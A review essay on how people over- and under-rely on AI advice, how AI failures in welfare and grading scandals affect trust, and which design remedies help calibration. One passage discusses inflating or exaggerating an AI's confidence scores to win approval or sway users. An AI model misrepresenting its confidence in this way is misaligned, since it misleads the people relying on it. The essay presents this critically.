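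Overruling an adviser loses more right answers when the adviser is more accurate. Suppose a person answers 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, an adviser answers 90 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 questions, they disagree on 34, and the adviser is right on 27 of those. If the person overrules the adviser in ten random disagreements, they lose about six right answers on average. If the adviser is right only 75 percent of the time, they lose about one.

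These advisers were simulated. Research on the weight of advice shows that people discount human advice too, so some rejection of good AI advice may have little to do with AI.

The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* made better use of their advisers and rarely missed a chance for help, perhaps because they often had no opinion to defend. In about half the cases, the players had no answer or little confidence in their own, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96.3 percent of the time. They also improved with experience. When their two AI teammates disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1 percent of the time at first and 75.0 percent by the end.

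In another part of the same quiz, the AIs could answer on a team's behalf unless the team muted them. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence to a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately muted it for the rest of the game.

But teams muted an AI too late in 73 percent of cases and too early in only 18 percent. These figures are based on hindsight, and some delay was unavoidable because a team can't know that an AI is bad at a subject until it makes mistakes. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have without it. So losing trust after errors was mostly useful for these experienced players, who saw every result.

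There is some evidence that businesses also under-rely on algorithms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that used them made fewer forecasting errors, although they may also have had better data or staff.

### The combined cost

To see how much these errors worsen decisions overall, we can compare people who have AI advice with people alone and AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes these comparisons across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95 percent of the systems, a human made the final decision. The results use Hedges' g, the statistic d corrected for small samples.

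| Performance of human and AI together | Average g |
|---|---|
| Compared with the human alone | 0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Compared with the better of the two, when the AI was better | −0.54 |
| Compared with the better of the two, when the human was better | 0.46 |

People usually did better with AI advice than without it, but on average the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. These losses came from cases where the AI alone was better than the human alone.

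Vaccaro and colleagues mention both over-reliance and under-reliance as possible causes. For decisions with a right answer, accepting wrong advice can't make a team worse than the AI alone, because the AI alone would have made the same mistake. The team does worse than the AI only if its people reject right advice more often than they correct wrong advice. So when the AI was stronger, teams lost more by rejecting good advice than they gained by correcting bad advice.

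One of the experiments asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. For every 100 reviews, people with the AI must have rejected four more of its right verdicts than its wrong ones. When the same researchers asked people to identify birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it.

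Most of these experiments predate current generative AI, but later evidence is similar. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Its margin of error (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps with the earlier one, so we can't conclude that the loss has grown. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

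A more serious challenge is that participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included experiments in which participants were told the right answers as they went along. The average g was −0.17 without this feedback and 0.12 with it. Neither figure was reliably different from zero, and the experiments differed in other ways, so this is only tentative evidence that the losses would shrink with experience.

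The quiz teams show that humans and AI together can do better than either alone. Their final answers were right 81.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.8 percent for their own first answers and 59.4 percent for a randomly chosen AI teammate. Even someone who always knew which teammate to pick would have reached only 77.6 percent. But the players were experienced, and the organisers had designed the questions so that humans and AI would struggle with different ones.

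## How harm and injustice change later trust

The forecasters and quiz players who lost trust in an AI had seen it make ordinary mistakes, and they could overrule it or switch it off. People who are subject to an AI's decisions usually can't do either, and a mistake may cost them their savings before anyone corrects it.

Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused tens of thousands of people. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) describes one of them, Justin Perry, a chef who had lost his job. The state fined him $10,000 and seized the family's tax refunds three years in a row. The Perrys lost their van and filed for bankruptcy. Michigan later dropped the charge and repaid $6,000.

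After an experience like this, someone might lose trust in the fraud system, in other AI systems, or in the agency that used it. They might also stop claiming benefits they are entitled to. These four reactions don't have to occur together. For example, if better software made Michigan's fraud checks reliable, former claimants might still refuse to deal with the agency.

### From one algorithm to another

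Algorithmic transference is people's tendency to generalise from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalise from one person's failure to other people. Longoni and colleagues tested it in 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 people.

In the first, participants read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. An algorithm had cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Other participants read the same article with "a person" in place of "an algorithm". Everyone then rated how likely it was that an algorithm (or a person) working for Kentucky would also get such calculations wrong, from 1 to 7. Three more experiments followed the same pattern:

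| Failure in the article | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disability care hours | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Unemployment fraud checks (participants from the technology sector) | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 |

In the first three experiments, the gap is about half a point. If we randomly picked one person who read about an algorithm and one who read about a human, the person who read about the algorithm would expect another failure more strongly about 60 times in 100. People with a technical background generalised as much as anyone else, so ignorance of computers probably doesn't explain the gap.

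None of these experiments had a control group that read about no failure. Some participants may have already thought that algorithms are worse than people at calculating benefits. Part of the gap would then reflect that belief rather than anything they inferred from the article.

### Why one failure spreads

Longoni and colleagues think people see AI systems as all alike. Psychologists have long found that people notice differences within their own group and overlook them in groups they don't belong to. In a survey, 300 people rated how much they saw various workers and algorithms as part of their own group. The workers scored 5.34 out of 7 and the algorithms 1.86.

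The 502 participants in the unemployment benefits experiment rated algorithms doing this kind of work as more similar to one another (5.60) than people doing it (4.46). In a statistical model, this difference accounted for about 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. But participants rated similarity after predicting the second failure, so some may have called algorithms similar to justify their prediction. Participants' scores on a 16-question test about AI made no difference to the gap in expected failure.

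A stronger test tried to change the belief that algorithms are alike. Some of the 403 participants read that different states use different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. Without this information, people rated the likelihood of a second failure at 5.28 for an algorithm and 4.39 for a person. With it, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If people simply disliked algorithms, the information shouldn't have helped so much. However, the information came close to telling participants that the first failure was irrelevant, and a real agency's statement would probably be less blunt and less believable.

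In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in four experiments with different settings. They trace it to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors, a view much like that of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants. The two explanations are compatible, since someone who thinks no AI can learn has a reason to treat all AI systems alike, but they suggest different remedies. An agency should explain how its system differs from others if people think all systems are the same, and show what it has fixed if they think systems never improve.

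Some people generalise more than others. In another of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, the gap was reliable only among people who scored above about 3.2 on a 1-to-5 scale of discomfort with new technology, where the average was 3.4.

The mere promise of human oversight also removed the effect. In this experiment, 304 people read that an algorithm or a person in Michigan had got most disability benefit calculations wrong, then rated the chance that a similar arrangement in Ohio would fail. The ratings were 5.39 for another algorithm, 4.60 for another person and 4.30 for an algorithm that assists a person who makes the final decision. Participants learned nothing about how well that person would check the algorithm's work.

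### Applying for benefits and trusting the agency

A claimant who expects a mistake may decide not to apply, which is the reaction that matters most for people who depend on a service. In three more experiments, Longoni and colleagues asked 700 people whether they would apply for a service they needed if their own state used an algorithm (or a person) to run it. Higher numbers mean greater reluctance.

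| Service | After an algorithm's failure | After a person's failure | Share of the gap explained by expecting another failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 | 25% |
| Cash aid for families (participants were parents or expectant parents) | 3.97 | 2.93 | 30% |
| Consumer protection | 4.36 | 3.56 | 24% |

The last column, which we calculated from the published estimates, suggests that transference explains less than half of the reluctance. Other causes could include a preference for dealing with a person. For disability benefits and family aid, the average participant was still more inclined to apply than not. The study measured stated intentions, and people who can't pay the rent may apply whatever they think of the software.

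The experiment on trust in government measured trust only in the police. Two hundred people read that an algorithm or a person had failed while helping a Pennsylvania county's police to prevent child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust the police in Rhode Island if those police used an algorithm or a person. Average trust was 2.52 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.02 for the person. The gap is large, but the low rating was for police who would themselves use an algorithm, so it doesn't show that one AI failure makes people distrust government in general.

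In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) measured trust in government itself. They gave 1,198 people in Britain descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Average trust was 3.21 when humans did the work and 3.71 when the text described only the benefits of AI. When the text added that people might not be able to contest the AI's decisions, trust fell below the level for humans. People's sense of having lost control over government decisions rose from 4.14 to 5.36 out of 7. The text described a general risk and mentioned no scandal or victim. An agency that gives people no way to correct its mistakes could therefore lose trust even before they hear of a mistake.

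### Less outrage, wider distrust

People are often less angry at an algorithm that discriminates than at a person who does the same. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues had 804 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women. In the first round of screening, either an algorithm or a human resources specialist had systematically given women lower ratings. Outrage averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist. Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice (59 versus 75), which statistically accounted for the difference in outrage.

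The researchers first tested 240 people, found no reliable difference and then enlarged the sample, which can make a chance difference look real. But five further experiments on race, age and gender discrimination, one with 1,503 people in Britain, gave the same result as the enlarged sample.

Using an algorithm did less to reduce outrage at the company itself. In another experiment, Bigman and colleagues measured this outrage before and after participants learned of the discrimination. Outrage rose from 24 to 65 if the company used an algorithm and from 11 to 60 if it used a person. The increase was smaller with the algorithm, but participants had been angrier at that company to begin with, and the final levels weren't reliably different. When participants compared two discriminating companies side by side, they judged the one that used an algorithm slightly less harshly (54 versus 60).

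In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that they held public organisations just as responsible for algorithmic discrimination as for human discrimination. They assigned more responsibility if the organisation had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside developer had. An agency might therefore avoid some blame by buying a system, even though it chose to use it.

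People can feel less outrage and still distrust more widely, because outrage depends on why something happened, while distrust is an expectation about what will happen next. A driver whose brakes fail won't think the brakes meant any harm, but will want to know which other cars have them. Seeing AI as a machine could produce both reactions, since people may think that a machine has no prejudice of its own and that similar machines will fail in the same way.

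This combination could be bad for claimants. Outrage leads people to demand punishment and to organise, so an agency may face less pressure to fix its system when people are less outraged. Distrust may also keep people who need a benefit from applying. But this is an inference from separate experiments, and the Dutch survey suggests the loss of pressure may be small.

### People with more reason to distrust

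People whom an AI system treats differently can react in opposite ways, which averages can hide. *Prejudiced interactions with large language models (LLMs) reduce trustworthiness and behavioral intentions* (Petzel and Sowerby, 2025) reports three experiments in which people saw either unbiased exchanges with ChatGPT or exchanges in which its answers contained racial or gender disparities in salary. Black Americans and women rated language models as more trustworthy after the unbiased exchanges, and those who trusted the models more were more willing to use them. White Americans, however, were more willing to use the models when the prejudiced answers matched their own implicit racial biases, as were men when the answers matched their implicit gender biases.

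A survey of everyone's trust might therefore show little change after such an incident, even though the people at risk had come to trust the AI less and some of the others had come to trust it more. The people at risk are better calibrated when they are warier, because the biased answers would have cost them money.

Two studies suggest that people also react more negatively to algorithmic discrimination when it looks more like human prejudice and less like a technical fault. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, report that members of protected groups, such as racial minorities, react more negatively when an algorithm seems to sort people into social categories as humans do. Bigman and colleagues found that people were more outraged by a discriminatory algorithm if its programmers were men at a company known for sexism.

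Harm by humans can make people more open to AI. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had applied for food aid in the United States and been refused at least once. One, who said a caseworker had lied in their file about their earnings, expected an AI to be neutral, but still preferred to get information from caseworkers because of their experience. Another worried that an AI would be "more likely to deny people". Some said they would be more comfortable with a chatbot from a university or food bank than one from the government, while others preferred a government website.

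All ten participants tried a chatbot that explained the food aid programme's rules. Some wanted to check its answers with the benefits office, but five accepted them without checking, even though the researchers had warned them about errors. Being refused aid hadn't made these people generally distrustful, and half may have trusted the chatbot too much. The sample is tiny and comes from one online forum about food aid, so it can't show how common these reactions are.

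Experiencing a failure may also affect trust differently from reading about one. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people rated failures of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They were more willing to delegate again after failures they had experienced than after ones they had only read about, and they thought the failures they had experienced were less serious. One explanation is that people give more weight to a risk they read about than to the same risk learned from experience. But people who had been badly harmed may have stopped using agents, which would leave the more forgiving users to report experience. These users had also chosen the tool that failed, whereas someone in Justin Perry's position had no such choice and much more to lose.

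### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of fraud over childcare benefits, according to VU Amsterdam's *Restoring public trust in the Dutch Tax Administration*. The authority stopped their benefits and demanded large repayments. Families fell into debt, couples divorced and some parents lost custody of their children.

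A risk model contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013, it selected applications for officials to check and counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. But it was officials who interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay the full benefit even over small mistakes, and who refused payment plans to parents they considered fraudulent. The accusations also began years before the model was introduced, so it can't have caused the whole scandal.

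The effect on trust is harder to establish than the harm. I&O Research's *Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties* (2021), a poll for the newspaper NRC, concluded that the scandal had damaged trust in government more than either the coronavirus crisis or the handling of earthquake damage from gas drilling in Groningen. But a single poll taken afterwards can't measure how far trust fell.

Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low* tracks trust over time. In the last quarter of 2022, 25 percent of people had confidence in the lower house of parliament, the lowest figure since the series began in 2012. Almost 80 percent had confidence in the judiciary, the police and health care, so people hadn't lost faith in every public institution. Other events also affect trust. The pandemic and a change of government came in those same years, and trust briefly recovered in autumn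 2024 after a new cabinet took office, then fell again, according to DutchNews.nl's *Trust in Dutch politicians and parliament falls to record low*. None of these figures measures trust in the office that accused the parents.

A yearly survey of benefit recipients could come closer. The tax authority started it in 1994, and Dienst Toeslagen (2024), the agency that now pays the benefits, says the survey covers trust and has used a similar method for many years. Comparing answers from before and after 2018, when the scandal became public, would at least concern the right institution, but it would still mix the accused parents with everyone else. Van der Grient and Kay (2021), in *Behoeftenonderzoek onder mogelijk gedupeerden van de kinderopvangtoeslag*, surveyed possible victims about their trust in government, but only after the harm had happened, so there was no earlier measurement of the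 same parents to compare.

### Robodebt and the 2020 exam grades

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used no AI. It compared the income that benefit recipients reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match, the system could spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculate a debt.

Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. They earned $26,000 (13 × $2,000) that year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 each, so they appear to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. This conclusion is wrong for anyone with irregular work, even though the arithmetic is right.

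The government chose to treat such averages as evidence of debt and to make recipients prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before. This was unlawful, as the department's own lawyers had warned in 2014. The scheme raised false or unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and in 2020 the government agreed to repay them. A more accurate program following the same rule would have produced the same debts.

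The government cancelled school exams in England in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. An algorithm from the exam regulator, Ofqual, then assigned grades mainly from the school's past results and each pupil's place in the ranking. It lowered almost 40 percent of teachers' A-level grades, which universities use to decide admissions. A strong pupil could lose a grade because earlier pupils at the same school had done poorly. Pupils in very small classes kept the grades their teachers gave them, which tended to favour private schools.

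Keeping national results close to those of earlier years was a political decision. The algorithm largely achieved this, but that did not ensure fairness to each pupil. Four days after the A-level results were published, the government gave pupils the grades their teachers had given them wherever these were higher.

National polls can't show how either case affected trust, because the pandemic was changing people's trust in government at the same time as the Robodebt repayments and the English grades. For Robodebt, a useful study would compare people who received a debt notice with similar welfare recipients who didn't, ideally with measurements of trust from before 2015. For the exam grades, it would compare pupils whose grades the algorithm lowered with pupils whose grades it didn't change. Even then, if confidence in grades later recovered, that wouldn't show that people trusted the algorithm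 again, because teachers set the grades in 2021 and exams returned in 2022.

### When losing trust is justified

Distrust of a system that has made unjust decisions is well calibrated until someone fixes the system. Whether people should also distrust other systems depends on what those systems share with it.

Suppose one benefits tool in five has a serious fault, and Michigan's is one of them. If Ohio built its own tool independently, its chance of a serious fault is still 20 percent. But if there is a 50 percent chance that Ohio bought the same tool as Michigan, the chance of a serious fault rises to 60 percent (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20). Participants who generalised from one state to another weren't necessarily unreasonable, because most didn't know who had made either system.

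Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* describes a 2023 analysis of commercial systems for images, speech and text, which found that different systems tended to fail in similar ways. Longoni and colleagues consider it unlikely that government systems resemble one another, since agencies use different contractors or build their own. That was a fair point about older software, but agencies that build on the same few language models may give people even more reason to generalise from one system's failure to others.

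When a policy is at fault, distrust of AI is misdirected. After Robodebt, people would have been right to doubt the department's debt notices, but avoiding all AI would not have made them safer. They might reasonably trust the department again once it had dropped the rule behind the notices and the people who defended that rule no longer ran the scheme.

Many people never get the information they need to direct their distrust so precisely. AlgorithmWatch's *How and why algorithms discriminate* points out that people are usually unaware when a more powerful party automates decisions about them. A parent who knows only that the tax office accused them can't tell whether to blame a model, an official or the law.

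People who distrust an agency may still be better off claiming from it. Suppose a parent is entitled to €6,000 and a wrongful fraud demand would cost €30,000. In purely financial terms, claiming is worthwhile if the chance of such a demand is below 20 percent. A family without savings might reasonably refuse a much smaller risk, since they could lose their home over one demand. The risk also differed between groups. The Dutch model counted foreign nationality against applicants, so a parent without a Dutch passport had good reason to be warier than a Dutch neighbour with the same income.

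### What can restore trust

A corrected system deserves more trust, but the people it harmed may have no way to see the improvement. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, players relearned how much to trust an AI over 45 low-stakes rounds. A claimant may receive only one decision a year, and it may determine whether they can pay the rent. Independent checks that claimants can read about would have to replace some of the repeated experience that the players had.

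Longoni and colleagues stopped distrust of one AI system from spreading to others by telling people, in a few sentences, that the systems came from different contractors. They recommend that agencies explain such differences. This would improve calibration if the systems really do differ. But if another state had bought the same faulty tool, the same explanation would turn justified caution into over-trust.

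Correcting the decision itself can repair some of the damage, if it happens quickly enough. English pupils got better grades within days, although some had already lost their university places. Australians got their money back, often years later, but a refund couldn't undo the stress of the debt or give back the time they had spent fighting it.

The Dutch government went further and paid victims at least €30,000 each. It initially expected several thousand victims but compensated 44,000 people. In June 2026, NRC reported that at least 20,000 of them weren't victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Payments to those people would total at least €600 million.

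The disputed cases concern whether the tax authority wrote to parents before stopping their benefits. If it hadn't, the government treated the parents as victims because they'd had no chance to respond. Officials warned from the start that, according to the records, many of these parents had received a letter. A government audit confirmed the records in 2026, but NL Times reports that the responsible politicians had blocked their use because they feared seeming to treat parents unfairly again. The finance ministry didn't explicitly deny the report. It said it couldn't know how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file, and that it had chosen to believe parents because people widely assumed the records were incomplete.

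That choice makes more sense as an attempt to repair trust than as a way to identify victims. The tax authority had harmed parents by refusing to believe them, and demanding proof again could have repeated the harm. But the generous rule led to a different mistake, paying large sums to people the authority hadn't harmed. This may reduce taxpayers' trust in the government and lead people to doubt genuine victims' stories.

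Victims may also want other things more than money. In a consultation in the winter of 2023–24, people harmed by the scandal and members of the general public asked for recognition, a commemoration, lessons about the scandal in schools, more transparency and a government that is better at correcting itself. In *Vertrekken vanuit vertrouwen*, an essay the tax authority commissioned, Bal and Stok (2024) likewise argue that trust has to start with sincere listening and real acknowledgement.

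Using an algorithm doesn't seem to reduce the demand for redress. When Bigman and colleagues asked Norwegian technology workers about discrimination in hiring, the workers wanted a public apology, an internal investigation and an effort to hire more women about equally whether a person or a program was at fault. Such measures may not restore trust, however, even when people want them. The Dutch government could test whether an apology or a payment does by measuring parents' trust before and after they receive one, and comparing them with parents who are still waiting.

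## What helps people judge when to rely on AI

Apologies and repayments come after a wrong decision, but designers have also tried to help users catch wrong advice before they decide, by changing what users see, when they see it or what they do with it.

A good remedy has to change which advice people follow. Making users more cautious isn't enough, because they may then reject correct advice along with incorrect advice.

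### Confidence scores

A confidence score is an AI's estimate of the chance that a particular answer is right. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 80 percent of the answers marked 80 percent are right.

Calibrated confidence scores don't always help people decide when to rely on a tool. Suppose a tool drafts rulings on 100 appeals, gets 70 right, and gives every draft a score of 70 percent. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help a referee decide which drafts to reject. If the tool instead accurately scores 50 drafts at 90 percent and the other 50 at 50 percent, a referee who is right 70 percent of the time in both groups can follow it on the first 50 and ignore it on the rest. That gives 45 + 35 = 80 right rulings, ten more than either would get alone.

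In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how people respond to confidence labels on an AI's answers. Each of the 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles. After answering each one, they saw a simulated AI's answer, marked with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label was helpful on eight puzzles, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and misleading on seven, where it showed the reverse. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the labels were helpful, but by only 2 when they were misleading. Misleading labels made people accept more wrong advice and reject more right advice.

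The paper calls this a comparison of calibrated and miscalibrated scores, but calibration is a property of many answers, not of one. A well-calibrated AI still gives ten wrong answers for every 100 it marks as 90 percent certain. The 20-point gain comes only from puzzles where the label happened to be a good guide, so it is closer to a best case than to what people would gain from a real system with calibrated scores. The experiment does show that people follow the label. They also rated confident advice as more useful, which gives a company that wants good reviews a reason to inflate its AI's confidence scores.

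Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* that users rarely notice such inflation. In their first experiment, 126 people identified which of three American cities a photo showed, with help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group.

| AI's average confidence | People who noticed the mismatch | Misuse (adopting wrong advice) | Disuse (rejecting right advice) | Gain in accuracy from advice |
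|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | no mismatch | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

Inflated scores increased misuse, and scores that were too low increased disuse. Either way, people lost more than a third of the benefit of the advice.

In a second experiment, the researchers told 126 other people whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback on ten practice photos. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. With the overconfident AI, misuse was 32 percent instead of 41, but disuse was 80 percent instead of 73, and the gain in accuracy was about the same as before. People could have corrected for the inflated confidence by treating a score of 80 as 70, but they also lost trust in the AI's predictions, which were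 no less accurate than before.

Confidence scores also help less when people misjudge their own accuracy. A referee who feels 95 percent sure but is right 70 percent of the time will overrule a tool that accurately reports 85 percent confidence. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people whose confidence in their own answers didn't match their accuracy more often misjudged when to rely on the AI. Showing them the AI's confidence did not by itself improve their performance or how appropriately they relied on it.

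Accurate confidence scores may not produce the best decisions. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which exaggerating an AI's confidence sometimes improved people's accuracy. Exaggeration could offset people's tendency to give advice too little weight. But it works by misleading them, and it would make their decisions worse whenever the AI was confidently wrong.

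### Why explanations persuade

An explanation helps people judge an answer only if right answers tend to come with more convincing explanations than wrong ones. For a reader who follows the rules of probability:

odds that the answer is right, after reading = odds before reading × (chance of a convincing explanation if the answer is right ÷ chance if it is wrong)

Suppose a tool is right 80 percent of the time, and a convincing explanation comes with 95 percent of its right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones. Reading such an explanation should raise a reader's confidence in the answer only to about 81 percent. A reader who now feels 95 percent sure is more confident than the explanation justifies. If only 30 percent of the wrong answers came with a convincing explanation, the same explanation would justify about 93 percent confidence.

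Language models can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as well as for a right one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how this affects people who can't check the answer themselves. They showed high school graduates eight very hard science and maths problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

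One group saw only the answers. Each other group also saw either the AI's "reasoning trace" (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. We calculated the acceptance rates for wrong answers from the paper's other figures.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
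|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

People who saw the reasoning trace made just as many correct judgements as people who saw two-sided arguments, so the figures don't quite support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The trace made people more willing to accept any answer. The two-sided arguments led them to accept fewer wrong answers, which makes these arguments the better choice where accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake. With only 25 people in each group, though, even the difference between 53 and 47 percent could easily be due to chance.

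Larger experiments also find that explanations make people rely more on AI. In a controlled experiment described in the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), this happened whether a language model's answers were right or wrong. Over-reliance was lower when answers cited sources or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, both of which give readers something to check. But according to *Is That Clear?* (2026), which describes the same research, explanations and sources can also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

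People may treat agreement within an AI system as proof that its advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice that combined an assessment of the car's photos with one of its specifications. Some participants saw the two assessments separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing them agree still made people follow the advice more, while seeing them disagree had no effect. Agreement is probably a good sign in many real systems, but the participants had no evidence that it was in this one.

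Explanations may both reduce and increase a person's reliance on wrong AI advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether cars cost more than $15,000, and about half saw which features had influenced the AI's estimate. People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice. But they also tended to see the AI as more competent and more responsible for the result, and people who held these beliefs more strongly tended to follow more wrong advice. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but only measured the beliefs, after the task, so the beliefs may not have caused the behaviour.

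An AI could explain its doubts instead of defending its answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) compared the two approaches in a fact-checking task. People found the explanations helpful, particularly when the AI was right or very confident, although they needed a warning least in those cases.

Overall, explanations seem to add little to AI advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis in which AI help improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's prediction did not improve it further.

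### Disclosing a system's limitations

A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't tell users where to look for them. The review of AI advisers describes an experiment with 400 people that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words for which the model had low confidence, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. According to Palod and colleagues, such measures reduced over-reliance but didn't improve appropriate reliance.

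More specific information might work better. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 British adults to rate 15 predictions from an AI that assesses photos of skin lesions for cancer. Most participants first saw examples of the AI's confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. One group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction.

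The researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. Compared with an introduction without examples, this disclosure reliably changed how closely trust ratings matched performance on three of the six measures, and how closely accuracy estimates matched it on four. The examples alone had no reliable effect on either match, and nothing in the introduction reliably changed people's overall trust in the system after the researchers accounted for differences between participants.

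In a study by Ventura and colleagues, the cases people saw and the introduction mattered about equally for trust ratings. Participants saw one of five sets of cases, and the set accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with about 5 percent for the introduction. The researchers conclude that the cases mattered much more, based on the gap between trust and performance, where the set accounted for about 31 percent of the variation and the introduction for 3 percent. But the AI's performance differed between the sets, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had given the same rating.

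Participants made no medical decisions, so the experiment can't show whether the disclosure would have reduced over-reliance or increased under-reliance. Users can at least look for blurring, just as a referee who is warned that a tool sometimes misses documents can compare the draft with the list of evidence.

### Answering first and asking for advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people must think before accepting advice. A system might delay its recommendation, show it only on request, or require users to give their own answer first.

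Spillner and colleagues describe three earlier studies in which answering before seeing the AI's advice seemed to help. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people who answered first over-relied on the AI less than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with an AI less often. In a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, answering first improved people's performance.

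In Spillner and colleagues' own experiment on student dropout, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 58 percent, although people who answered first spent longer on the task. The researchers suggest that these people became more open to the AI's view after working out their own.

The results may conflict less than they seem to. Performance can improve without a drop in over-reliance, because people also do better when they agree more often with an AI that is more accurate than they are. Buçinca and colleagues' comparison group also saw explanations, which may have increased its over-reliance. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the wrong advice concerned the same four students for every participant, so the result may depend on those cases. Still, answering first is hard to recommend as a general remedy because it can make over-reliance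 worse.

What users do after seeing the advice may matter more. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which questions that made people reason about a language model's answer helped them spot flawed claims. However, it also notes that people tend to give lower ratings to designs that make them deliberate.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested other ways of delaying advice. People judged whether two photos showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the advice immediately for half of the pairs and had to request it for the other half. They requested it only 27 percent of the time. When they had to request advice, they did slightly worse if the AI was right and somewhat better if it was wrong, though the improvement could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was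 about the same either way.

In the second experiment, people saw the AI's verdict and could also ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. Those who asked for the score followed the verdict less often, even when it was right. They had probably asked because they already doubted the verdict.

In the last experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the advice only if it differed from their answer. The table converts the results to mistakes per 1,000 pairs of photos.

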